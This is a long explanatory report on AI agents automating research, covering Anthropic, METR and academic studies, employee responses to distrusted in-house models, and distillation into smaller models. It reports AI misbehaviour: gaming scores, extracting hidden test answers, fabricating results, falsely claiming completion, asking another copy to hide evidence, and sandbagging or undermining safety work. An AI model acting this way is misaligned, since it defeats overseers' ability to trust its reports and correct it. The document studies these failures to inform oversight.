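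Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a gain in real training speed, because it depends heavily on how much the original code could be improved. The comparison between models is still sound because they all start from the same code. The test also gives a model little opportunity to report false results, because the measured time would contradict them, so it shows almost nothing about whether the model would report truthfully if nobody were timing the code.

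Anthropic's next experiment was closer to real research. It gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Anthropic scored them by the share of a performance gap that they recovered:

(score achieved − weak supervisor's score) / (score with correct answers − weak supervisor's score)

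Suppose the weak supervisor alone gets 60 percent of questions right, and the strong model gets 80 percent when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers actually recovered 23 percent of the gap, which in this example would bring the strong model to 64.6 percent. The agents recovered 97 percent, which would bring it to 79.4 percent. The researchers spent about a week on the problem. The agents spent a combined 800 hours, probably about ten times as long as the two people worked, and used roughly $18,000 of computing.

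The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This doesn't mean they cheated or misreported anything. They were trying to raise a score in a small experiment, and did, but Anthropic would ultimately want a method that works on the models it sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents never had to decide what was worth measuring.

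### More than one number

One way to get a result that transfers is to run several different checks on it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* for ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, looking for ways to retrain a small model so that it misbehaved less.

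Before each trial, the agent wrote a short paper describing its method. The system locked the paper so that the agent couldn't invent a new rationale after seeing the result. Each trial trained the small model for about 30 minutes and was scored on three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. Each benchmark score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour the training had covered. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that covered 80 percent of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53 percent.

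The agents never saw the test questions, and they didn't know about one further benchmark. On that benchmark, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains didn't generalise. A lab can therefore get much more from the same agents by checking their work more broadly.

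Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the behaviours, allowing up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct comparison, but they see it as evidence that people should choose the tests and agents should search for methods that pass them.

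In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. This is close to what a lab would want from its own models. With about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full training. However, the score covers only ten behaviours, and it comes from the same kind of automated audit on which Sonnet 5 was trying to improve performance.

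### When a model games the number

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted a method unchanged to get a higher score by chance. In 10, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8 it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. Some attempts fell into more than one category. None of the 39 produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported. But Opus 4.8 both did the research and reviewed the suspicious records, so it may have missed tricks that a different reviewer would have noticed. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

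Cheating can matter much more than this. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it included code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

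METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may be too harsh, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. Counting the attempts as successes gives Sol credit for work it didn't do, but a lab that missed the cheating would have seen only that estimate, which is the highest.

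The scores on these programming tasks were reliable only if the model couldn't reach the answers or tamper with the scorer, even though automatic scoring should have made the tasks easy to check. The problem also appears outside METR's tests. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card for GPT-5.6.

Models seem to cheat more when honest work can't succeed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 percent of cases by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent. Most ordinary programming tasks are possible, so these rates would greatly exaggerate the problem in everyday work. In research, though, people may not know in advance whether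 a task is possible, and finding out that it isn't can be a valuable result.

### Choosing the next step

Researchers can run a good experiment when a different one would have been more useful. To test whether its models could choose better, Anthropic searched sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of those moments and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step.

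The judge preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. When it repeated the test on 127 moments in which the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

Suppose that all moments in research resembled one sample or the other, and that a fraction x resembled the detours. If Mythos Preview also won 20 percent of the time at the strong moments, its suggestion would be the better one more than half the time only if:

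0.64x + 0.20(1 − x) > 0.5

Always following the model would make sense only if researchers were going astray more than 68 percent of the time. Asking for its opinion when a project has stalled is much easier to justify.

The 20 percent figure shows that the Claude judge didn't simply favour suggestions from Claude, but nobody carried out those suggestions. The judge had information about where the researcher's choice had led and had to predict where the model's would have led, which is a much weaker check than timing a program. If Anthropic trained a model to win this comparison, it would reward suggestions that sound sensible to another Claude model in hindsight, and the test couldn't confirm whether those were also the best ones.

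### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a whole research question instead of a single decision. They took the questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in character. The original authors graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

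Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use, and additional money for computing. They read the literature, fixed faults in their rented machines, and ran hundreds of experiments, nearly all without human help. The original authors still rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own first attempts, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned up to 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. After several signals failed, the agent working on tables concluded that no useful signal of that kind existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Each agent sent drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance. The agents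 responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to reward. The agents started with claims that would have been easier to publish but gave them up when the evidence went against them. When a new experiment seemed to overturn one agent's disappointing conclusion, the agent checked the statistics and found that the reversal was an error. Subagents, which did parts of the work, invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent had instructions to double-check them and caught all five. Most of the colleagues the researchers had surveyed beforehand expected the agents to cherry-pick results.

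The agents were largely honest about what they had done, but their research was still poor, which is a problem for both arguments. Rewarding honest reports would have corrected little in these papers, since the agents' main failing was poor judgement. But the agents didn't simply do whatever would satisfy a reviewer either, and perhaps nobody had trained them to satisfy reviewers of this kind. A lab might now do so, because the AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the original authors complained about. Kirgis and colleagues warn that because both papers were bad, they can't tell whether these reviewers recognise good research or just reject everything.

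Two papers are a very small sample. The authors who graded them knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's software, and found most of the same weaknesses. They could not test Anthropic's strongest models, and newer models may do better.

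These weaknesses may not slow a lab down much. Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at that. If Anthropic is right, a lab can become much better at building capable models while its agents remain bad at research that calls for judgement. Safety research probably needs more judgement than capabilities research does.

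### Worse work on safety research

Carlsmith points out that a lab can correct a mistake that ruins a training run and try again, but may not get a second chance if a mistake leads it to believe that a dangerous model is safe. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that a lab can eventually judge its capabilities research by objective results such as revenue, but must rely on fallible human judgement for alignment research, which aims to get models to do what people intend.

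Carlsmith is more hopeful than this suggests. He thinks much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, often with cheaper experiments than capabilities research, and that labs could automate it first and then use it to improve how they check everything else. Chen and colleagues report results that support him on the more measurable part of the field, but they acknowledge that these results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

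A model might also do worse work on purpose. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview examines six ways a model inside the company could raise the risk of later disasters, and the first two concern safety research. One is broad sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability across many tasks. The other is targeted undermining, where it damages particular pieces of work, for example by altering the results of a safety study. Anthropic doesn't believe that Mythos Preview has dangerous goals that would lead it to do either. It rates the overall risk from all six as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

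Targeted undermining leaves something for a reviewer to find, such as a changed number or a bug, but the reviewer may still miss it. Carlsmith compares this to checking an employee's code, where a review that catches innocent mistakes may not catch bugs the employee is trying to hide. Science has a good record of correcting errors, but it has rarely had to deal with many researchers trying to make it fail.

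Sandbagging is harder to detect because the work may contain no errors. Suppose eight of a model's ten suggestions for speeding up training work, but only three of its ten suggestions for detecting deception do. The lab can see that the model did worse on safety but not why. Detecting deception may be the harder problem, or the lab may have trained the model less on such tasks.

Anthropic's report covers neither honest mistakes nor deliberate misuse by people. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think honest mistakes could be enough to cause a disaster. Training agents on human approval discourages only the errors that reviewers notice. The remaining errors may also be unlike those people make. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that the test is for scheming. A human researcher would be unlikely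 to do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

They also warn that results from similar agents are likely to be wrong together. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of missing a real danger. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, and all miss the danger when it is false, that probability is at least 5 percent. Agents that share the same weights and training data may well make the same assumptions, and they can produce studies faster than people can identify those assumptions.

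Labs have commercial reasons to work on this problem. Carlsmith notes that designing products, planning a business and searching for cancer treatments all involve work that is hard to evaluate, so a lab that wants to sell models for these purposes must learn to evaluate it. Some of what it learns should carry over to safety research. But he worries that a lab could automate most of its capabilities research before it had much need to learn how to evaluate such work.

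### Planted errors, replication and comparison

A lab can test its reviewers by planting errors for them to find. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team prompts an agent to hide mistakes in a collection of research papers and another team tries to catch them with AI help. Carlsmith suggests something similar for conceptual work, using philosophical arguments with subtle flaws. People who couldn't spot the flaws unaided would try again with AI help, which would show whether it improved their judgement.

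A lab can also use planted errors to estimate roughly how many real ones remain. Suppose it plants 50 errors and its reviewers find 40 of them, along with 20 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found about 80 percent of the real ones too, so there were about 25 and 5 remain. But if training has already removed the errors that reviewers tend to notice, the rest will be harder to find. If the reviewers found only 40 percent of the real ones, there were about 50 and 30 remain. The exercise therefore tends to overstate how well reviewers do, unless the planted errors are as subtle as the real ones.

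Replication is good at catching lucky scores and fabricated results. If an agent resubmits the same method until it gets a good score, the method will usually do worse when someone reruns it, and an invented result will seldom recur. Trying a method on different models is a stronger test, and it exposed the limits of Anthropic's 97 percent result. But replication doesn't correct bad reasoning. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents wrote code that reproduced every result in their papers, yet the original authors mainly objected to the choice of data and the conclusions.

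A lab can test the conclusions themselves only on questions whose answers it already has. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results. Kirgis and colleagues do a version of this with unpublished papers. These tests are hard to build because each question requires experts who have already spent months on it. They are hardest to build for the safety of very capable models, where they are needed most, because nobody yet has the answers to the main questions.

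Comparing models can help expose sandbagging. If two models do equally well on capabilities research but one is much worse at safety research, the lab has reason to investigate it. The comparison is less useful if both models come from the same lab, because they may have learned the same faults. A competitor's model would be a better check, but a lab may not want to show a competitor its safety research. Kirgis and colleagues got similar results when they switched from Anthropic's model to OpenAI's, which suggests that the two companies' models share some weaknesses.

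A lab can also look at how a model did the work, which outside customers usually can't. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's written reasoning and told it about incidents inside the company, including times when the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these incidents, and partly credited OpenAI's policy of not training against what models write in their reasoning, since such training could teach them to hide their intentions. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, though it says the review didn't change its conclusions.

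METR also warns that it might become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because those models may only have learned to avoid detection. A lab that trains its models until the monitors stop finding problems could end up with either honest models or models that hide their dishonesty better. METR thinks telling these apart requires deep access to the lab's internal systems, which outside evaluators do not get in ordinary pre-release tests.

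## What employees can do about a model they distrust

Employees who use a lab's newest model every day may come to distrust it before any formal test gives the lab a reason to. An engineer who has caught the model inventing results can complain to the team that trains it or stop using it. The economist Albert Hirschman studied this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines how people respond when a firm, organisation or state gets worse. He called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice".

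### Hirschman's theory

Customers who dislike a product can exit by buying another one. Sales then fall, and the managers look for the cause. Exit is easy because customers don't have to explain themselves, but managers learn from it only that something is wrong. Voice, or complaining, takes more effort and may achieve nothing, but it lets customers describe the fault.

When leaving is easy, fewer people may stay to push for improvements. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which kept losing freight to lorries, even on long routes that suited trains, and still didn't improve. He argued that the customers who cared most about good service switched first, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain. The managers could also rely on public money, so the lost revenue put little pressure on them.

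A lab could end up in a similar position with its own staff. Suppose 1,000 engineers use an in-house model, and the 50 most demanding write half of the useful fault reports. If those 50 switch to a competitor's model, the lab loses half of its useful reports, but use of the in-house model falls by only 5 percent and sales don't fall at all, because staff don't pay for it.

Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people stay and try to improve something they could leave. It gives voice time to work. But he thought complaints were more effective when the people making them could still leave, and political scientists have since modeled this as a simple game. Suppose that making a model more honest would set a lab back 10 units of research progress, and that the lab gains 30 units from having its staff use the model. If the staff complain and will otherwise switch to another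 model, the lab loses 30 units by ignoring them and 10 by listening, so it listens. If they have nothing to switch to, it loses nothing by ignoring them. It can also ignore them if their use of the model is worth only 5 units, because it would then lose less by letting them switch.

The game leaves out the lab's own interest in the complaint. A lab may be glad to learn about a fault that is slowing its research, whether or not anyone threatens to leave. The threat matters most for faults that the lab would rather not fix.

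### How open exit is

An employee who wants to stop using the newest model can use no model at all, or switch to an older one or a competitor's. Google's rules on competitors' models are the best documented, and they have changed considerably. Sakshi Post's *Google Tells Staff to Get Approval Before Using External AI Coding Tools* describes a June email, apparently from 2025, from a vice president of engineering telling software engineers to use only internal models for coding. They needed approval to use outside tools for anything else.

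Some engineers wanted more choice. In January 2026, Dogan, a Google engineer, wrote publicly that Claude Code had generated in an hour what a Google team had built the year before, though PPC Land notes that Dogan later added important context. By April, most Google employees still could not use Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because of security concerns, according to The Star's *Google's internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026). One former employee said staff with a business case could request an exception. Three said some Google DeepMind teams were using Claude Code, including teams working on Gemini, Google's own model.

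In September, Google gave engineers across the company access to Claude Opus 5. Infobae's *Por qué Google permitirá que sus empleados usen Claude después de negarse* (2026) reports that each engineer has a quota and can use the model only inside Antigravity, Google's coding platform. A Google spokesperson confirmed the change and said that Gemini was still the company's main model for internal development.

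The quota limits what Google can learn from its engineers' choices. If an engineer wants to use Claude for 60 percent of her work but her quota covers only 20 percent, the usage figures will show 20. But Infobae points out that the arrangement gives Google an internal comparison. If engineers consistently choose Claude for one kind of task, Google learns where Gemini needs to improve. Google can see at least some of what its engineers do with Claude, whereas railway managers couldn't see what their former customers did after switching to lorries.

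Amazon has also become more permissive. According to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026), its engineers protested in February about having to get approval to use Claude Code for production work, even though Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic. Amazon has since allowed employees to use both Claude and Codex.

Microsoft and Meta have done the opposite. Microsoft gave its developers Claude Code, which many preferred to the company's own Copilot CLI, then withdrew the licences. The Decoder cites an internal memo that presented this as consolidation, and unnamed sources who said Microsoft also wanted to cut costs before its financial year ended in June.

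Meta and Microsoft are trying to reduce their employees' use of Claude, according to The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude*. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* gives figures from that report. Meta's Claude Code users fell from roughly 60,000 earlier in the year to about 30,000, mostly because the company nudged people towards its own tools. Microsoft has cut its projected spending on internal use of Anthropic's technology this year by a third, from $1 billion.

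After this pressure, about 30,000 people at Meta were still using a competitor's tool, and Microsoft still expected to spend around $670 million. Microsoft says its engineers remain free to choose other models. Employees at these companies can therefore switch to other models fairly freely, though managers discourage it and can restrict it at short notice.

Working without AI is probably much less attractive, since many developers in METR's second trial did not want to do so even for pay. Employers may also object. One former Google employee told The Star that performance reviews took AI use into account, though Sakshi Post had earlier reported that they did not do so formally. An engineer who distrusted Gemini and could not use Claude might then have had to use Gemini anyway or accept a worse review. According to Infobae, Google's engineers were particularly frustrated that they had to show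 they used AI while the company denied them the tools they considered most effective.

An older model from the same lab is easier to obtain, since customers may still be using it. People have had more time to find its faults, so staff know better when to check its work. But the same company trained it, often with similar methods, so it may mislead them in similar ways. It is also usually less capable, so an engineer who falls back on it may be slower than colleagues who don't.

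These examples come mostly from companies whose engineers thought a competitor had a better coding tool. Staff at Anthropic have less to gain by leaving, because they can use internal models that nobody outside can buy. Exit may therefore be least attractive at the labs with the strongest models, where a model's faults could also do the most damage.

### What competitors' contracts forbid

Even if an employer lets its staff use a competitor's model, the competitor's terms may forbid using it for their work. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using Claude to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without its express approval. TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy* quotes this clause in its report on Anthropic cutting off OpenAI's access in August 2025. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools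 shortly before the launch of GPT-5, in direct violation of the terms. OpenAI replied that it had used its access to compare models, not to train them.

OpenAI and Google have similar clauses. The Decoder's *Meta restricts use of Claude Code and Codex* explains that all three companies prohibit customers from using a model's outputs to build competing systems. They are worried about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to acquire some of its abilities without doing the original work. The worry is reasonable, since Elon Musk admitted in April that his AI company, xAI, had partly distilled OpenAI's models.

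A lab can accidentally train its model on the output of another company's model. If an engineer at Meta adds a program written by Claude to the company's codebase, and Meta later trains its own model on that codebase, the model learns partly from Claude. Meta has told engineers not to use AI outputs to create test tasks or to analyse code, and it temporarily stopped some work with Claude Code and Codex. An internal memo warned of serious disputes with partner companies if their models' outputs reached Meta's training data.

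These rules don't rule out all use of Claude by a competitor's engineers. An engineer who maintains a payroll system, for example, is not building a rival model. But the restrictions apply most clearly to training data, tests and training code, so a researcher who distrusts the in-house model is least likely to have an alternative for that work. The researcher also has the most reason to want one there, because an undetected fault can affect the next model as well as the current one.

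Contracts can allow exceptions. Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies it with cloud computing, so the two companies have reasons to accommodate each other. It is unclear whether Anthropic had approved the use of Claude Code by teams working on Gemini.

### What a lab learns when its staff switch

Engineers in the reported cases mostly switched because they found a competitor's tool more effective, which is different from distrust. They may consider a tool less effective if it gives false reports, but they could still have switched to a model that worked faster and gave false reports slightly more often. Some may also have preferred the software around the model, such as the way it displays changes or runs commands, rather than the model itself.

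Google responded by trying to improve at coding. Android Authority (2026) reports that the company considered Anthropic's coding models better than comparable Gemini models and formed a "strike team" of researchers and engineers to catch up. Exit therefore pushed Google to improve, as customers' departures push other firms, even though the engineers' choices cost it no sales. But the pressure was mainly to improve capability. If Claude and Gemini had been equally good at coding and Gemini had been less honest, fewer engineers might have switched, and Google might not have formed a team to fix that.

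Google also risked Hirschman's problem with the railways. The teams working on Gemini are presumably among the people best able to recognise and correct its faults. If they use Claude Code for their daily work, they will encounter fewer of those faults. A former employee defended the practice to The Star, saying that you want "the best people to use the best tool, even inside Google". This is probably right for their immediate work, but it could slow Gemini's improvement unless Google asks them to spend some time with both tools.

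### Complaining from inside

In its memo about Claude Code, Microsoft makes a similar case for keeping staff on its own tool. It says it can work directly with GitHub, the software platform it owns, to adapt Copilot CLI to its code and security requirements. Microsoft can't as easily ask Anthropic's engineers to do the same with Claude Code. In Hirschman's terms, Microsoft is giving its developers less exit and promising that their voice will have more influence.

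Raising concerns should be effective inside a lab, because employees are experts and can easily reach the people training the model. They can also refuse to approve a change that a model has written, which stops bad work without requiring anyone to decide whether the whole model is untrustworthy.

Few employees can refuse to approve a model. At Anthropic, research leadership decided when to end the 24-hour block on Mythos Preview, and most of the employees who would use the model had no formal say. They could report problems afterwards, and their reports contributed to the changes Anthropic made during pilot use. But Anthropic also relied on automated checks, so it is unclear how much the reports achieved alone.

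Clear public cases of employees' complaints delaying a launch are hard to find, but OpenAI has documented a launch that went ahead despite testers' doubts. In April 2025, the company was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that formal evaluations and trials with a small number of users looked good. OpenAI released the update, found that it flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and began withdrawing it within days.

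The testers had noticed a real problem but could not yet measure it. Employees who distrust a model will often be in this position, since a sense that its reports are too confident is hard to weigh against a rising benchmark score. OpenAI later said it would give such judgements more weight. The case also shows a limit of customer pressure, because early users had liked the version that the experts doubted.

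Staff also have their own reasons to keep quiet. Many own shares in the company or will receive them over several years. Fortune (2026) describes the "generational wealth" that senior researchers could gain when Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Shares give an employee some reason to report a fault that would embarrass the company later, but they reward her only for protecting the company, not for protecting everyone else. If a bad result wastes 50 hours of the lab's time and 150 hours of outsiders' time, as in the earlier example, only the lab's 50 hours will affect the value of her shares.

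Deadlines also discourage voice. An engineer who reports a vague suspicion a week before a release may delay colleagues who have worked on it for months, and she may be wrong. Belief in the company's mission can encourage or discourage objections. Someone who joined a lab to make AI safe may feel obliged to object, or may decide that the lab must stay ahead of less careful competitors and that the fault can wait. Hirschman recognised that loyalty could suppress complaints as well as encourage them, especially when people have given up a lot to join an organisation and find it painful to admit that it has disappointed them.

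A researcher can also threaten to leave the company. This is a much larger threat than switching to another coding tool, since a lab may lose little when one engineer stops using its model but a great deal when it loses someone competitors are eager to hire. It is probably one reason senior researchers are listened to. But the threat works poorly for most everyday faults, because managers know that few people would quit over a model that sometimes claims to have run a test when it hasn't.

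### Dissent about the company

Some employees leave their labs, but leaving doesn't necessarily mean they distrust the lab's models. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with DeepMind's chief executive, was working on AI coding at Google in April, according to The Star. By June, he was leaving for Anthropic. A Fortune journalist who had interviewed him many times thought he probably saw a better scientific opportunity there and doubted that money was the reason. If so, he was choosing where to do research, and he could have made that choice even if he trusted Gemini completely.

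Other employees object to what their companies are doing. In July 2026, employees in the industry wrote a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", whose title refers to the speed of AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before he fully owned the shares the company had promised him.

Coxon's willingness to give up money is good evidence that he was sincere. The letter is evidence that people inside the industry are also concerned about the pace of development, and they have more to lose by saying so than outside critics do. But neither is much evidence of whether a particular model fabricates results or can be trusted with a dataset. A researcher might think the current models are honest and useful, and be alarmed because useful models bring more powerful ones sooner. Conversely, an engineer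 who complains every day about a model's false reports may have no objection to the company's plans.

The two kinds of dissent also call for different remedies. If an employee complains that a model gives false reports, the lab can retrain it, and the employee can check whether it has improved. A better coding agent won't satisfy someone who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast. They may need to persuade the company's leaders, its competitors or a government, and may have to speak publicly, though whistleblower law protects only some disclosures.

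Resignation doesn't fully work as exit here either. A researcher who leaves a lab because its work could kill everyone is still in danger from that work, whereas a customer who gives up on an unreliable car no longer has to worry about it. Hirschman discussed this problem in the case of American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in the government. They could tell themselves that things would be worse without them, and that reason seemed stronger as the war got worse. Their colleagues grew used to their objections and could predict them, which made the objections easier to ignore.

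## Large models kept inside to train smaller ones

A lab can use a large model to train a smaller one and sell only the smaller one. It can then profit from the large model even if its staff seldom use it directly. This is distillation again, but within one company, with the large model as the teacher and the small one as the student. The student usually ends up better than it would have without a teacher, and it stays cheap to run. Customers who pay for the student also help pay for the teacher.

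### Four ways to train a student

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary text shows a smaller student model only which token came next, whereas a larger teacher model can also supply the probabilities of all the others. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) uses an example from image recognition to explain why the extra probabilities help. A classifier is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. The teacher's probabilities include this difference, which the label "BMW" omits.

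Very small probabilities have almost no effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues enlarged them by raising a number called the temperature, T. If z(v) is the score of token v, its probability is:

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(w)/T)

The sum runs over every token w, and T is normally 1. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 87, 12 and 2 percent. At T = 4 they are about 51, 31 and 19 percent, so the student learns much more about the two less likely tokens. The student trains at the same high temperature and goes back to T = 1 afterwards.

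Training then reduces the gap between the teacher's probabilities, p, and the student's, q. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over every position in the text:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)]

The divergence between the teacher's and student's output distributions is zero when the two match exactly. If the lab also trains the student on correct answers, it multiplies this divergence term by T², where T is the temperature, because a higher temperature otherwise weakens the term's influence by roughly that factor.

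In one experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a large network made 67 errors on a test of handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146 when trained by itself and 74 when it also learned to match the large network's outputs. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected a general bias against answering "3", the smaller network still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the large network assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

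A simpler method is to have the teacher write answers and train the student to predict them, token by token. This conveys less information per example, but it needs only the teacher's text, so competitors can use it too. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used this method to pass reasoning skills from its R1 model to smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families.

Both methods have a weakness when the teacher writes the text, because the student sees only situations the teacher gets into. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to watching a chess grandmaster, whose positions a novice will rarely reach. Instead, the student can write its own attempt while the teacher grades each token. Reinforcement learning also uses the student's attempts, but often gives a single reward for the whole attempt, which doesn't show where the student went wrong.

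Labs that grade in this way usually reverse the divergence and minimise KL(q‖p), as *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* explains. The direction matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens 50 percent each and the student gives them 99 and 1. The forward divergence is 1.61 and would grow without limit as the 1 percent shrank, while the reverse divergence is 0.64 and would never exceed 0.69. Reverse KL therefore lets a small student settle on one good way of answering, but heavily penalises tokens that the teacher considers very unlikely. The student can even overtake the teacher. In an experiment in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), training raised a student the same size as its teacher from 14.4 percent on school mathematics problems to above the teacher's 20.5 percent.

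The fourth method is filtering. The teacher writes many solutions to a programming problem, and the lab runs them and trains the student only on those that pass the tests. Where code can't run, another model can judge it. Filtering lets a lab get good data from an unreliable teacher, but it throws away much of what the teacher writes. It also depends on the tests, since a solution that passes without solving the problem still goes into the data.

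### What it would cost to sell the teacher

Larger models cost more to run. In December 2024, Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus, its largest model, and $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. These prices are out of date and include a profit margin, so they are only a rough guide to the difference in running costs.

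Suppose the large model writes 100 billion tokens of training data. At $75 per million tokens, the data costs $7.5 million. If customers then use 10 trillion tokens, serving them costs $750 million at the large model's price and $150 million at the smaller model's. If running costs are proportional to prices, the training data saves up to $600 million and pays for itself after customers use 125 billion tokens, or 1.25 percent of the total. If only one solution in five passes the filter, 100 billion usable tokens cost $37.5 million, which is still a small part of the saving.

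However, if customers would pay the same $750 million for 10 trillion tokens from the large model, at $75 per million, the lab would do better to sell it. Keeping the model back makes sense in this example only if the student is nearly as good, or if few customers would pay five times as much for the difference. Understanding AI argues that a real lab with a dramatically better model would probably have sold it, because OpenAI had just begun charging $200 a month for its best reasoning model, which showed there was a market for expensive models.

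A lab can sell a large model and also use it to train smaller ones. The cost of serving customers explains why a lab might limit sales of its largest model, but refusing to sell it at all suggests another reason as well, such as a shortage of chips or fear that rivals will copy the model.

### The dispute over Claude 3.5 Opus

Anthropic announced in June 2024 that it would release Claude 3.5 Opus later that year. In October it released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, and removed the promise about Opus from its website. Bloomberg reported that Opus was behind schedule, in a story about large training runs that had disappointed the labs.

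Patel, Nishball and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, gave a different explanation that December in *Scaling Laws* (2024). They claimed that Anthropic had finished Opus and that it had performed well, but that the company had kept it in-house to help train the new Sonnet by writing synthetic data and scoring answers. Because Sonnet improved a great deal and cost about the same to run, they saw no economic reason for Anthropic to release Opus.

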